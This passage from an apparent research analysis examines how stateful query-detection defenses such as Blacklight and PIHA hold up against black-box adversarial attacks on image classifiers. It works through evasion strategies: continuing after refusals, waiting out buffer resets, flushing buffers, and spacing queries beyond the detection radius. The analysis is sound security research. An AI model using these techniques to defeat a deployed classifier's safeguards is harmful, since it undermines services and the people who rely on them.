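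Blacklight refuses each flagged query, and because its buffer is shared across all accounts, opening a new account doesn't get the attacker any extra answers. Refused queries still count against the attacker's query budget, and the attacker also loses money if the service charges for them. At the $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries that Feng and colleagues quote, an attacker would pay $100 to $150 for 100,000 queries, nearly all of them refused.

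The attacker learns that the detector found the refused query similar to an earlier one, but learns nothing about the model's answer. The refused query also goes into the buffer, so further queries close to it will match it too.

Honest customers have the same problem. If a customer resends a refused picture, it will match the stored copy. A defender could otherwise exempt exact copies by repeating the earlier answer, but a refused picture has no earlier answer. Unless the defender makes some other exception, the customer gets no answer for that picture until the buffer is next emptied. False positives can therefore do more harm than Li and colleagues suggest when they argue that the customer loses only one answer under this policy.

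Refusing flagged queries stops a search only if the detector flags a large share of the queries. If it flags one query in 51 and the defender refuses it, the attacker needs 2 percent more queries. When Li and colleagues tested the 2019 detector on CIFAR-10, refusing flagged queries, between 78 and 100 percent of attacks succeeded, depending on the type of attack. Some of the failures may not have been due to the detector, since attacks on undefended models also run out of queries.

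This was a harsh test, because the 2019 detector was designed for services that ban flagged accounts. The defender loses nothing by emptying the buffer after each detection if the account is about to close. If the detector kept the stored queries, it could flag every query from the 51st on, or 99.7 percent of a Boundary attack that needs 14,720. Li and colleagues say the detector empties the buffer to limit computation, since its search time grows with the number of stored queries.

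High coverage within an account wouldn't stop an attacker who can open others. After the first refusal, the attacker would leave, just as after a ban, and collect 50 more answers from another account. If each account has a separate buffer, refusing a query therefore sets the attacker back nearly as much as banning the account. Only a global buffer makes the number of accounts irrelevant.

### Returning a false answer

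A third response is to answer a flagged query falsely. In principle, this can hurt the attacker more than a refusal. Suppose the detector flags a random share $c$ of the queries in a gradient estimate. If the defender refuses them, the attacker gets $n$ true answers from

$$\frac{n}{1-c}$$

queries. If the defender answers them at random, the false answers stay in the average. They shrink the part that points along the gradient by a factor of $1-c$ but leave the noise about as large as before. Since noise in an average falls with the square root of the number of queries, the attacker now needs about

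$$\frac{n}{(1-c)^2}$$

queries for the same accuracy. At a coverage of 96.4 percent, refusals would multiply the number by 28 and undetected false answers by about 770.

This advantage disappears if the attacker can tell which answers are false. Feng and colleagues expect that an attacker could recognize random answers from their distribution and discard them, as if the defender had refused to answer. Their more basic objection is that random labels can give the attacker a "free" adversarial example. Suppose an attacker sends a correctly classified image twice. The second copy matches the first, so the defender returns a random label. That label is wrong nine times in ten with ten classes, and almost always with a thousand. When it is wrong, the service has misclassified an unperturbed image, which meets the definition of an untargeted adversarial example for any $\varepsilon$.

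If the defense answers flagged queries with random labels, the effect on an attacker depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who needs one particular wrong label out of a thousand would have to try about a thousand times. But if the model screens uploads and the attacker only needs a forbidden picture to pass once, a random label may let it through. The defender could exempt exact copies of earlier queries from random answers, but a copy with one altered pixel would still match an earlier query and get a random label.

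False answers also harm honest customers without their knowledge, whereas a refused customer at least knows that there is no answer. The 20,000 honest queries that a large service might flag each day could all receive false answers that customers have no reason to doubt. Li and colleagues decided against this response for other reasons. Misleading answers take more computation and record-keeping, and the defender has to make sure that none of them accidentally helps the attacker.

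### Distorting every score instead

Some defenses give misleading answers without storing any queries. *Dashed Line Defense*, by Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), leaves the predicted label unchanged and alters the margin, the gap between the model's two highest scores. It divides the range of possible margins into intervals, and each interval into narrow strips. The reported margin rises with the true margin in every other strip and falls as the true margin rises in the rest. An attacker who sees the reported margin shrink can't tell whether the image is closer to being misclassified.

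On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a Square attack with 2,500 queries reduced an undefended model's accuracy to 1.6 percent. With the distorted scores, accuracy stayed at 72.3 percent. Fu and colleagues then tried three modified versions of the attack, and the most effective lowered accuracy to 60.9 percent.

This approach needs no similarity test and refuses no queries, but it distorts the scores for every customer who uses them. It also leaves the labels unchanged, so it has no effect on decision-based attacks such as HopSkipJump, which use only labels, whereas a refusal withholds both labels and scores.

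Other defenses add random noise to the scores. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) object that an attacker can average this noise away with more queries. Their deterministic method shifts the scores so that the slope an attacker measures points away from the true one. It too leaves the predicted label unchanged. A query buffer might work well alongside noisy scores, because averaging out the noise takes many closely spaced queries, which the buffer would flag.

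### How Blacklight's refusals affected each attack

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight's refusals against five attacks, using 100 source images from CIFAR-10 and 50 from ImageNet. The attacks were the Boundary attack, HopSkipJump, two variants of NES, and ECO, a score-based attack that treats the search as discrete optimization and estimates no gradient. Each attack had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label within a perturbation budget of 0.05 and 100,000 queries. When Blacklight refused every flagged query, no attack succeeded on either dataset.

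A simple model shows how much of this result can be explained by coverage alone. Suppose the defense refuses queries at random, and the attacker can replace any refused query with an equally useful one. An attack that needs $n$ answers then takes $n/(1-c)$ queries, where $c$ is the coverage. The table applies this formula to the median number of queries each attack needed without a defense.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: coverage | Undefended median | Predicted with refusals | ImageNet: coverage | Undefended median | Predicted with refusals |
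|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, scores | 98.4% | 1,961 | 123,000 | 97.6% | 10,213 | 426,000 |
| NES, labels only | 98.4% | 6,447 | 403,000 | 95.2% | over 100,000 | over 2 million |
| Boundary | 68.8% | 2,076 | 6,700 | 94.9% | 69,509 | 1.4 million |
| ECO | 99.6% | 760 | 190,000 | 99.9% | 3,066 | 3.1 million |
| HopSkipJump | 96.4% | 957 | 27,000 | 98.3% | 12,625 | 743,000 |

For ImageNet, the model's predictions are consistent with the result, since every predicted median is far above 100,000. Refusals explain less of label-only NES's failure, because fewer than half of those attacks finished even without a defense.

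On CIFAR-10, the model fails for two attacks. It predicts that a typical HopSkipJump attack would finish in about 27,000 queries and a typical Boundary attack in about 6,700, but none of the 100 runs of either attack finished within 100,000 queries. At the measured coverage, a Boundary attack that used its whole budget would have received about 31,000 answers, 15 times the number it normally needs, and that gap is too large to be due to chance.

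One possible explanation is that the attacks stopped before using up their budgets. Feng and colleagues state that earlier work, including the Blacklight tests, used a standard baseline in which an attack ends at its first refusal. If so, the attacks failed because Blacklight flagged each of them at least once, and its coverage did not affect the outcome.

The attacks that Li and colleagues ran on Blacklight probably continued after the first refusal. They describe a persistent attacker who continues after being refused, and their results for the 2019 detector make sense only if the attacks did so. That detector first flagged a query after 52 to 54 queries on average, while the median attack needed at least 760. Nearly all the attacks would have failed if they had stopped at the first refusal, yet at least 78 percent of each type succeeded. The same reasoning applies to Blacklight unless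 the two detectors faced attacks run under different rules.

The other explanation is that Blacklight refuses the queries that matter most to the attack. It flags queries that are close to earlier ones, so the ones it misses are likely to be widely spaced. In a HopSkipJump round, these would include the first midpoints of the binary search, but almost none of the tightly clustered queries around the boundary point would be answered. Under the random model, about 3.6 percent of the clustered queries are answered, but the true share could be close to zero.

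Most refusals in a Boundary attack probably come late in the search. The attack's inward steps are proportional to the remaining distance, so its queries move closer together as the image approaches the original. The attacker may get answers to most of the early queries but few of the later ones. The share of queries flagged can also rise once refusals begin, because an attacker who can't advance keeps sending queries around the same point.

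To help separate the two explanations, Feng and colleagues compared attacks that stop at the first refusal with otherwise identical attacks that replace a refused query with a fresh random one, up to a set number of tries. They used 100 images from each of CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebA-HQ (celebrity portraits). The table gives success rates against Blacklight.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: stops | Continues | ImageNet: stops | Continues | CelebA-HQ: stops | Continues |
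|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, scores | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Boundary | 0% | 7% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 51% |
| SurFree | 0% | 79% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 93% |

HopSkipJump never succeeded, whether or not it continued, which supports the view that it loses the answers it depends on, although the limit on replacements may also have contributed. For Boundary, both explanations seem partly right. Continuing helped, but only 7 percent of the runs on CIFAR-10 succeeded at the easier task of producing any wrong label, whereas the random model predicts success for more than half of the runs at the harder, targeted task.

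Ending each run at the first refusal can greatly understate an attack's success. Under this rule, SurFree has a success rate of zero. When the attack continued on CIFAR-10, 79 percent of runs succeeded, and the successful runs took only 48 queries on average. The effect was just as large for PIHA, a perceptual-hash detector that also refuses queries and has a global buffer. Against PIHA, continuing raised the Boundary attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 0 to 80 percent and Square's from 29 to 90 percent.

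The premise therefore holds best when the defender uses a global buffer to decide which queries to refuse and the attack depends on closely spaced queries. SurFree also gets nothing usable from a refused query, but it needs few of the answers that Blacklight withholds.

### Waiting for the buffer to empty

A query is refused only while the earlier query it matches stays in the buffer. Regular buffer resets limit storage and let the defender replace Blacklight's secret salt, but they also let an attacker stop at each refusal and continue after the next reset. Li and colleagues simulated this strategy on CIFAR-10 with 100 runs per attack and reported the average number of resets before success. The waiting times below are calculated from those averages.

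| Attack | Queries | Resets | Wait with daily resets | Wait with hourly resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 1,125 | 1,092 | 3 years | 45 days |
| Boundary | 6,160 | 2,285 | 6 years | 95 days |
| ECO | 5,133 | 5,132 | 14 years | 214 days |
| NES, scores | 12,695 | 11,471 | 31 years | 16 months |
| NES, labels only | 67,099 | 65,837 | 180 years | 7.5 years |

Most of these attacks get barely more than one answer per reset. The Boundary attack gets 2.7, so it needs fewer than half as many resets as ECO, even though its search is longer.

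A three-year wait would deter most attackers, and the service may well replace its model in that time, which would shift the decision boundary partway through the search. But the delay applies to each image separately. An attacker could search on a thousand unrelated images at once, sending about one query a day for each, and finish them all in about the same three years. The wait also depends on the reset interval. With hourly resets, HopSkipJump would finish in about a month and a half.

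Chen and colleagues make the same kind of calculation for a buffer that drops each query after a fixed time. If the buffer keeps queries for 100 hours, an attacker who avoids each detection by waiting has to wait 100 hours each time. Avoiding the Boundary attack's 288 detections this way would take a little over three years.

A buffer can also hold a fixed number of recent queries, which an attacker can push out by sending unrelated queries instead of waiting. If it holds the last 10,000 queries from each account, avoiding 288 detections would take about 2.9 million queries, or $4,300 at $1.50 per thousand. In a global buffer, other customers' queries would push out the old ones at no cost to the attacker. On a service with ten million queries a day, a buffer of one million would turn over every 2.4 hours, so 1,092 turnovers would take about 109 days.

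The defender has enough memory for a larger buffer than this. Li and colleagues say a fingerprint takes at most 32 bytes per hash, or 160 bytes in the default configuration. But a default fingerprint has 50 hashes, so their formula gives 1,600 bytes. Their estimate of 2 GB for a million fingerprints also fits only the larger figure. At 1,600 bytes each, the fingerprints from a day of ten million queries would take up 16 GB, which an ordinary server can hold.

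The 2019 detector needs less space per query, storing a code of 256 two-byte numbers in 512 bytes. A single user who sent the maximum of 1,800 queries a minute for 100 hours would fill 5.5 GB, which Chen and colleagues priced at 14 cents a month.

False positives limit how long the defender can keep queries more than storage does. If Blacklight kept its fingerprints for 30 days instead of one, the storage would grow to about 480 GB, which is still manageable for a large service, and the HopSkipJump attacker would have to wait 90 years. But Blacklight would compare each honest user's query with 30 times as many stored pictures. As long as chance matches are rare, false positives from unrelated pictures would rise about thirtyfold, and a customer whose picture was wrongly refused could wait up to a month for an answer.

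## How refused queries disrupt each step of the search

The third premise in the case for stateful defenses is that a search needs answers to closely spaced queries, which is truer of some operations than others. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), which proposes a later stateful defense, traces most near-duplicate queries to estimating the gradient and finding the boundary.

The calculations below assume attacks at their default settings and, unless another dataset is named, Blacklight's default settings on CIFAR-10, where an image has $d = 3{,}072$ pixel values. The detection radius is given as a straight-line ($\ell_2$) distance, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. By the simple calculation given earlier, noise of 2.1 grey levels, a distance of 0.46, gets past Blacklight about half the time. The 4.0 grey levels that Lee and colleagues measured correspond to a distance of 0.87. A radius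 of 0.5 is therefore a reasonable round figure, if a little low.

### Estimating a direction

NES places the queries for one estimate so close to the current image that any two are at most about 0.11 apart. Blacklight should therefore refuse all of them except perhaps the first. It might accept the first because the attacker has just taken a step, which changes every pixel value by 0.01 and moves the image by 0.55, roughly the detection radius.

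One answer in 50 queries would be 2 percent. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Li and colleagues, Blacklight missed a similar share of this attack's queries, 1.6 percent. The match may be partly luck, because Blacklight also missed 1.6 percent of the queries from label-only NES. That attack sends 2,500 queries for each estimate, so about 40 per estimate were missed, far more than one.

NES estimates the slope along each noise vector from the difference between the probabilities returned for two mirrored queries. If the defender refuses one of the queries, the attacker can't estimate the slope. Using the remaining probability alone in the formula would give the vector a weight of the same sign whether the slope runs up or down, so the attacker would step in a random direction.

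How much worse an estimate gets when some of the slopes survive follows from a short calculation. Let $g$ be the true gradient, scaled to length one, and suppose the attacker learns the exact slope along $n$ random vectors $u_i$ whose entries are independent with variance 1. Up to a constant factor, the estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (g \cdot u_i)\, u_i .$$

The part of each term that lies along $g$ is $(g \cdot u_i)^2$, which averages 1, so the estimate contains about one unit of the true gradient however many terms there are. The rest of each term points sideways. A random vector in $d$ dimensions has a squared length of about $d$, and so, on average, does each term. Because the sideways parts point in unrelated directions, averaging $n$ of them reduces their squared length to about $d/n$. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore

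$$\cos\angle(\hat g, g) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + d/n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{n}{d}} \quad \text{when } n \ll d .$$

| Usable answers $n$ | Cosine, CIFAR-10 ($d$ = 3,072) | Cosine, ImageNet ($d$ = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.026 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.018 |
| 25 | 0.09 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.003 |

An answer is usable here if it yields a slope. An attacker who already knew the probability at the current image could get a slope from every further answer, so 50 answers would give a cosine of 0.13. NES gets only 25 slopes from its 50 queries, which give a cosine of 0.09.

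A cosine of 0.09 means the estimate is almost at right angles to the gradient, yet the attack works. The reason is the length of the step. Of the 0.55 that the image moves, about $0.55 \times 0.09 = 0.05$ is along the gradient. On the 299-pixel images that Ilyas and colleagues attacked, the cosine is only about 0.01, but moving every value by 0.01 now covers a distance of 5.2, and the product is again 0.05. The number of dimensions cancels, leaving the step per value times $\sqrt{n}$. (Using only the signs of the estimate costs roughly another fifth.)

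Progress on a nearly linear stretch grows with the square root of the number of slopes the attacker measures. If the defender refuses half of these measurements, the attacker still makes 71 percent of the progress per step, and cutting progress to a tenth takes 99 refusals in 100. Mirrored pairs make NES more fragile because the defender must answer both queries in a pair for it to be usable. If the defender refuses half the queries at random, only a quarter of the pairs survive, which halves the cosine between the estimated and true gradients. Still, a defense has to refuse nearly every query in an estimate to ruin it. Blacklight refuses that many because queries this close together all match one another.

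### HopSkipJump's cloud

HopSkipJump uses labels, which carry less information than slopes. The same calculation with $+1$ or $-1$ in place of each slope gives a cosine of about $0.8\sqrt{n/d}$, so losing the size of the slope lowers the cosine by only about a fifth. For the first cloud of 100 queries, the cosine is about 0.14.

The cloud is also much tighter than NES's. At a distance of 10 from the original image, its radius is $10/3{,}072$, or 0.003, less than a hundredth of the detection radius. The average change to a pixel value is about 0.015 grey levels, too small to store in an ordinary image file. The attacker has just queried the center of the cloud while looking for the boundary, so even the first query in the cloud has a stored near-duplicate, and Blacklight should refuse all 100 queries.

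Chen, Jordan and Wainwright's attack includes a correction that makes the few answers that get past the defense even less useful. Before weighting the vectors, the attacker subtracts the average of all the answers from each one, which reduces the error when the queries fall unevenly on the two sides of the boundary. If only one answer gets through, it equals the average, so its vector gets a weight of zero.

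An attack that needs fewer answers still fails if the defense refuses all its queries. QEBA, a variant of HopSkipJump, draws its noise from a subspace with fewer dimensions. This lowers $d$ in the formula and raises the cosine for a given number of answers, if enough of the gradient lies in the subspace. When Feng and colleagues let the attacks replace refused queries with new ones at the default spacing, both QEBA and HopSkipJump still failed in every run against Blacklight and PIHA on all three image datasets.

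NES did better against PIHA. On ImageNet, 14 percent of its runs succeeded without a single refusal, after 9,283 queries on average, and on CelebA-HQ 39 percent did. Changing pixels by a quarter of a grey level was evidently enough to make those queries look new. PIHA's code may be unstable for some photographs, because tiny changes in color can greatly shift the hue of a nearly grey pixel or reverse the order of two neighboring blocks with almost equal totals. HopSkipJump's much smaller noise would rarely cause either change, which fits that attack's complete failure. Default NES sampling therefore lies well inside Blacklight's radius but outside PIHA's for some images.

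### Locating the boundary

In a binary search, each query lies half as far from the nearest earlier one as the query before it. Take a misclassified image at a distance of 10 from the original, with both images already in the buffer. The first midpoint is 5 away from each end. The next queries lie 2.5, 1.25, 0.63 and 0.31 from the nearest stored image. With a detection radius of 0.5, Blacklight answers four of these queries and refuses the fifth. In general, for a starting distance $D$ and a radius $r$, the number of answered halvings is

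$$k = \left\lfloor \log_2 \frac{D}{r} \right\rfloor .$$

Doubling the radius costs the attacker just one halving, so the exact radius matters little here.

HopSkipJump needs far more than four queries. By default, the $\ell_2$ version stops when the interval has shrunk to $d^{-3/2}$ of its starting length. *PopSkipJump* (2021), which extends the attack to models whose labels are partly random, restates this value. For CIFAR-10 it is about 1/170,000, which takes 17.4 halvings, or 18 queries in practice, and 14 of those queries fall inside the detection radius.

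The center must be located precisely so that queries in the cloud around it receive different labels. A random vector in 3,072 dimensions is almost parallel to the boundary, so a query at a distance of 0.003 from the center moves only about $0.003/\sqrt{3{,}072}$, or 0.00005, toward or away from the boundary. The center has to be about that close to the boundary for the labels to differ. After four halvings, it may still be as far away as 0.63, about ten thousand times too far. If the line meets the boundary at a shallow angle, the true gap is smaller, but it is unlikely to be thousands of times smaller.

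Refusing the halving queries would therefore disable HopSkipJump even if the defender answered every query in the cloud, because all 100 labels would be the same and subtracting their average would leave only zeros. Refusals hurt an attacker who doesn't need such a cloud much less. A misclassified image that lies 0.6 beyond the boundary is still misclassified, and that excess may be tolerable if the perturbation budget is several times larger.

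The radius of 0.5 comes from random noise, which pushes neighboring pixel values in different directions. A step along a straight line toward another photograph tends to shift them together, because both pictures are smooth. If all 20 values in one of Blacklight's windows sit at the same position within their bins and shift by the same amount, they all cross a bin edge at once. Half of the windows then change only once the shift reaches 25 grey levels, a distance of 5.4. If the values sit at independent positions, a shift of 1.7 grey levels, a distance of 0.37, is enough to change half of the windows. With a radius of 5.4, Blacklight would refuse even the first midpoint in the example.

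The tests by Li and colleagues suggest a radius nearer the low end. On CIFAR-10, Blacklight first flagged HopSkipJump after six queries on average. If two of the six were the end images, the fourth midpoint triggered the flag. For starting distances between 10 and 20, that puts the radius along the line between 0.6 and 2.5, so the attacker can halve the distance about three times before being flagged.

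For an untargeted attack, the noise figure may be more relevant. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright started those runs by blending the original image with random noise until the model misclassified it, so the line leads toward noise rather than another photograph.

### Taking a step

Chen, Carlini and Wagner wrote that successive queries lie close together because attacks take small steps and sample around each point. But many attacks start with large steps. In each round, HopSkipJump first tries a step equal to the current distance from the original image divided by the square root of the round number, so the steps shrink as the image gets closer to the original and as the rounds go by. The attack's convergence proof requires this shrinking.

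The table covers the targeted version of the attack on CIFAR-10. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright reported the median distances, and the rounds and steps follow from their default settings.

| Queries sent | Median distance from original | Round | First step tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.53 | 6 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 | 0.41 | 17 | 0.10 |
| 20,000 | 0.21 | 44 | 0.03 |

The steps start out longer than a detection radius of 0.5 and become shorter than it somewhere between 1,000 and 5,000 queries. From then on, Blacklight would refuse them as well. Refusals therefore become more frequent as the attacker tries to refine the image, but whether this matters depends on how small the perturbation has to be.

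Refusing the small steps probably mattered little for HopSkipJump in the Blacklight tests. Li and colleagues set the budget at 0.05 after normalizing the $\ell_2$ distance by image size. If they divided by $\sqrt{d}$, the budget was a distance of 2.8. This fits their undefended runs, in which the median attack finished after 957 queries, about when the median distance in the table reaches 2.53. An attack that stops at 2.8 never gets to the small steps, so it lost only the cloud and most of the halving to refusals.

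The share of queries that Blacklight flagged provides a check on this account. An undefended run of five rounds takes about 930 queries. With a radius of 0.5, the two end images, some 14 midpoints and five steps would fall outside it, or about 2 percent of the total. Blacklight missed 3.6 percent, so the estimate is somewhat low but in the right range.

Refusals also shorten the steps indirectly, by making directions worse. Suppose that the boundary near the current image curves like a sphere of radius $R$, against the attacker. A step of length $\xi$ along an estimate with cosine $c$ carries the image $c\xi$ past the flat surface that touches the boundary at the starting point. Nearly all the movement is sideways, and over that distance the boundary itself curves up by about $\xi^2/2R$. The image stays misclassified only if

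$$c\,\xi > \frac{\xi^2}{2R}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \xi < 2Rc .$$

The attacker gains the difference between the two sides, which is at most $Rc^2/2$. Since $c^2$ is proportional to the number of answers, an attacker with a tenth of the answers makes at most a tenth of the progress per step. On a flat stretch, the attacker would make about a third of the progress.

HopSkipJump halves the step until the model misclassifies the result. An unmodified attack can also treat a refusal as a failed step and halve the step again. The next query then lies even closer to a stored one, and every later attempt in the round fails.

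Li and colleagues nearly isolated the effect of the steps by imagining an attacker who always knows the exact gradient and so needs no queries to estimate it. They turned each step of two white-box attacks into one query. The Carlini-Wagner attack finished after 6.3 queries on average, and Blacklight flagged every run. Projected gradient descent, which takes larger steps, finished after 3.1, and Blacklight flagged 81 percent of the runs. Steps alone can therefore produce near-duplicate queries, but the other 19 percent of projected gradient descent runs ended before any appeared.

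They also reduced each recorded attack to ten evenly spaced queries. Blacklight still flagged 95 percent of the score-based NES runs and 91 percent of the HopSkipJump runs, even though most of the queries in each cloud were gone. For NES, this may be partly due to the perturbation budget. Five steps of 0.01 in the same direction change a pixel by the maximum of 0.05, after which it stops moving, so images from different stages of the search can remain similar.

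### Why the Boundary attack runs longer before the first flag

Only 48 percent of the Boundary attack's runs still triggered a flag after the same thinning. In full runs on CIFAR-10, Blacklight first flagged this attack after 28 queries on average, compared with two for NES. Li and colleagues attribute the delay to the attack's slow convergence and its starting point, an image of the target class far from the original.

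The starting point can't be the whole explanation, because HopSkipJump also starts from an image of the target class, and the defense first flags it after six queries. The difference lies in how the two attacks approach the original image. HopSkipJump starts by repeatedly halving the spacing of its queries, which shrinks by a factor of 16 within four queries. The Boundary attack approaches gradually, in steps proportional to the remaining distance.

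Suppose each move covers a tenth of the remaining distance. At a distance of 10, the moves have length 1, which is longer than a detection radius of 0.5. They fall inside the radius once the distance is below 5, which takes seven successful inward moves, since $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$. The attacker also spends queries on sideways moves and on candidates that lose the wrong label, so the defense could plausibly flag its first query after two or three dozen. With NES, the second query is already a near-duplicate.

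In the same example, the attack stalls at a distance of 5, where the moves become too short, well before the image is within the budget of 2.8. The attacker could continue by making each move a larger fraction of the distance, but the attack's own adjustment may work against this. The attack shortens its moves when too few candidates keep the wrong label, so if it counts refusals as failures, it shortens moves that are already too short.

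Because the first flag comes late, the attacker gets a few dozen useful answers at the start. These are enough only if the attack can finish with coarsely spaced queries.

### Square: one answer at a time, but one patch at a time

Square and SurFree use each answer only to decide whether to keep one candidate, so a refusal wastes one try and leaves the others usable. If refusals were random, these attacks would only take longer. NES loses more from the same refusals because it builds its estimate from pairs of answers, and one answer in a pair is useless without the other.

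In practice, refusals depend on how much of the image a candidate changes, which makes Square vulnerable to Blacklight. After the opening stripes, each candidate differs from the current image only inside one square patch. Pixels in that patch can change by up to 25 grey levels, but Blacklight's fingerprint depends on how many windows change, not on how much they change.

A patch with a side of $h$ pixels covers $3h$ consecutive values in each of $h$ rows. It touches at most

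$$h\,(3h + 19)$$

of the 3,053 windows in a CIFAR-10 image. A patch 10 pixels wide touches 16 percent of them, far too few to avoid a match. To change half of the windows, the patch has to be about 20 pixels wide, or 39 percent of the image. On ImageNet, with its longer windows, it has to be about 150 pixels wide out of 224. Square's patches also shrink. In a run of 10,000 rounds, Andriushchenko and colleagues halve the patch area after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 rounds, and four more times after that.

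Blacklight can also stop attacks that don't estimate gradients. In tests by Feng and colleagues, Square at its default settings never succeeded against Blacklight on any of the three image datasets, even when the attacker replaced refused queries with new ones. Versions of Square altered to evade the defense did succeed. ECO, which switches blocks of the image between the upper and lower limits of the budget, failed in every run when Li and colleagues had Blacklight refuse the queries it flagged.

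Square did much better against PIHA. On CIFAR-10, 29 percent of the runs succeeded before the first refusal, after about three queries on average. These runs finished before the search began to repeat itself. The opening stripes use the full perturbation budget in every pixel, and the model is sensitive to such patterns, so one or two more changes can be enough.

Replacing refused queries tripled Square's success rate on CIFAR-10 but helped much less on larger images, raising the rate only from 28 to 34 percent on ImageNet and from 23 to 33 percent on CelebA-HQ. The size of PIHA's blocks may explain this. PIHA treats two images as near-duplicates if their codes differ in no more than 5 percent of positions. A CIFAR-10 image has only about 20 blocks of 7 by 7 pixels, so even a small patch changes a large share of the code. An ImageNet image has about a thousand, so a patch has to cover roughly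 a twentieth of the image for the query to count as new, and PIHA starts refusing queries as the patches shrink.

### SurFree: large moves over the whole image

SurFree makes large changes across the whole image. At a distance of 10 from the original, a swing of 30 degrees moves the image by 5, ten times the assumed detection radius of 0.5. Even at a distance of 2.8, where the attack can stop, any swing of more than about 10 degrees moves it by more than that radius.

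The candidates are also far apart from each other. Random directions in 3,072 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so two swings by the same angle $\theta$ in different random directions, starting at a distance $D$ from the original, end about $1.4\,D\sin\theta\cos\theta$ apart. For $D = 10$ and $\theta = 30^\circ$, that is about 6, so an attacker can try many directions from one image without sending a near-duplicate.

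SurFree loses most of its binary search for the best angle, because Blacklight refuses those queries once they are close enough together. But no later estimate depends on the exact angle. If a swing of 15 degrees works and one of 30 degrees does not, an attacker who stops at 15 degrees shortens the distance by 3 percent, when the best angle in between might have shortened it by up to 13 percent. The attacker can try to make up the difference with the next direction.

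This explains why SurFree usually succeeded against Blacklight once the attacker replaced refused queries. Against PIHA, it succeeded in 74 percent of runs on CIFAR-10 and in every run on ImageNet and CelebA-HQ.

A detector for another kind of data gave a similar ranking. IIoT-SDA protects a classifier that detects malware in industrial devices from each program's code, represented as a grid of numbers. The detector compares each query with the 11 nearest ones from the same account. Feng and colleagues ended each test run at the first refusal. SurFree succeeded in 91 percent of runs, Square in 57 percent and NES in 10 percent, while HopSkipJump, QEBA and the Boundary attack never succeeded.

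Part of SurFree's advantage comes from its easier task. Feng and colleagues ran SurFree, Square and the Boundary attack untargeted, so any wrong label counted, but required NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA to produce one particular label. In undefended tests on CIFAR-10 by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, even the slow Boundary attack had a median distance of 2.78 after 1,000 queries when untargeted, compared with 7.83 when targeted. Feng and colleagues used the same normalized budget as Li and colleagues, which again comes to about 2.8. An untargeted search may therefore need only a few coarse improvements, which a defense that blocks fine ones can't prevent.

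An untargeted HopSkipJump would make a fairer comparison. Blacklight would still refuse the clusters of similar queries that the attack uses to choose a direction. But it would answer the first three or four binary search steps, which might already bring some images within the perturbation budget.

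## How far apart queries can be and still guide an attack

Refusing closely spaced queries stops a search only if queries farther apart can't guide it within the query budget. The fourth premise of the case for stateful defenses is that they can't. This premise is much weaker against attackers who see scores than against those who see only labels and have to find the decision boundary.

### Wider sampling with scores

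NES measures the slope of the probability $P$ along a random noise vector $u$ by querying two mirrored points on either side of the current image $x$. If $P$ changes linearly between them and has gradient $g$, then

$$\frac{P(x+\sigma u)-P(x-\sigma u)}{2\sigma}=\frac{2\sigma\, g\cdot u}{2\sigma}=g\cdot u .$$

The sampling radius $\sigma$ cancels, so a cloud of points ten times as wide yields the same slopes from the same number of queries. Wider spacing can also help, because the probabilities for the two points in a pair differ by more. A service that rounds its scores might return the same score for two points that are close together but different scores for two that are farther apart.

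The cost of a wider cloud comes from curvature. When $P$ is not linear, the same fraction equals

$$g\cdot u+\frac{\sigma^2}{6}\,P'''_u+\dots,$$

where $P'''_u$ is the third derivative of $P$ along $u$. The mirrored points cancel the second-derivative term, so the error starts small, but it roughly quadruples each time the radius doubles. More queries don't help, since they average out random errors and leave a bias in place. Over many noise vectors, the estimate approaches the gradient of a blurred version of $P$, with more blur at a larger radius. A blurred gradient can still lead to a misclassified image, as long as the blur doesn't hide the slope the attacker needs.

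An attacker who works from slopes therefore needs a spacing $s$ that satisfies

$$r < s < \ell ,$$

where $r$ is the detection radius and $\ell$ is the distance over which $P$ stays nearly linear. Below $r$ the defender refuses the queries, and above $\ell$ the answers mislead. If $r$ is larger than $\ell$, no spacing works and the premise holds.

On CIFAR-10, Blacklight's detection radius for random noise is between about 0.5 and 0.87. A sample with noise of size $\sigma$ in each pixel value lies about $55\sigma$ from the current image. To fall outside the radius, it would need a $\sigma$ of at least 0.009 to 0.016, which is nine to sixteen times the default.

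The upper limit is harder to determine, but transfer tests by Chen, Carlini and Wagner give one indication. They computed a gradient on a substitute model, moved every pixel value by 0.05 in a single step along the gradient's sign, and sent the result to a second, undefended model. That model misclassified 73.8 percent of the altered images, compared with 7.8 percent of the originals. The step covers a distance of 2.8, three to five times Blacklight's radius, so the gradient at the starting point was still a useful guide that far away. This shows that the loss kept rising over that distance, but not necessarily in a straight line.

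The same researchers' experiments with label-only NES are less favorable to the attacker. They raised the sampling radius from 0.001 to 0.01, which they describe as the highest value at which the attack still succeeded reasonably often. The samples then lie 0.55 from the current image, at the low end of Blacklight's radius, which leaves almost no room between the two limits. But label-only NES replaces $P$ with a rough count of labels, so an attacker who sees scores may be able to sample more widely.

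Chen, Carlini and Wagner doubted that their detector would work for services that return scores. Neural networks often behave almost linearly over short distances, so an attacker can estimate the score at one point from scores measured farther away. They report that score-based NES succeeded against their detector in this way.

### Wider sampling with labels

In a label-based attack, a random sample at distance $s$ from the center of the cloud is only about $s/\sqrt d$ closer to or farther from the boundary than the center is, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. Nearly all samples therefore get the same label unless the center is within about $s/\sqrt d$ of the boundary. The attacker has to locate the boundary to about that precision, which is 1/55 of the sampling radius for a CIFAR-10 image and 1/388 for an ImageNet image. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright built this ratio into HopSkipJump's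 default settings.

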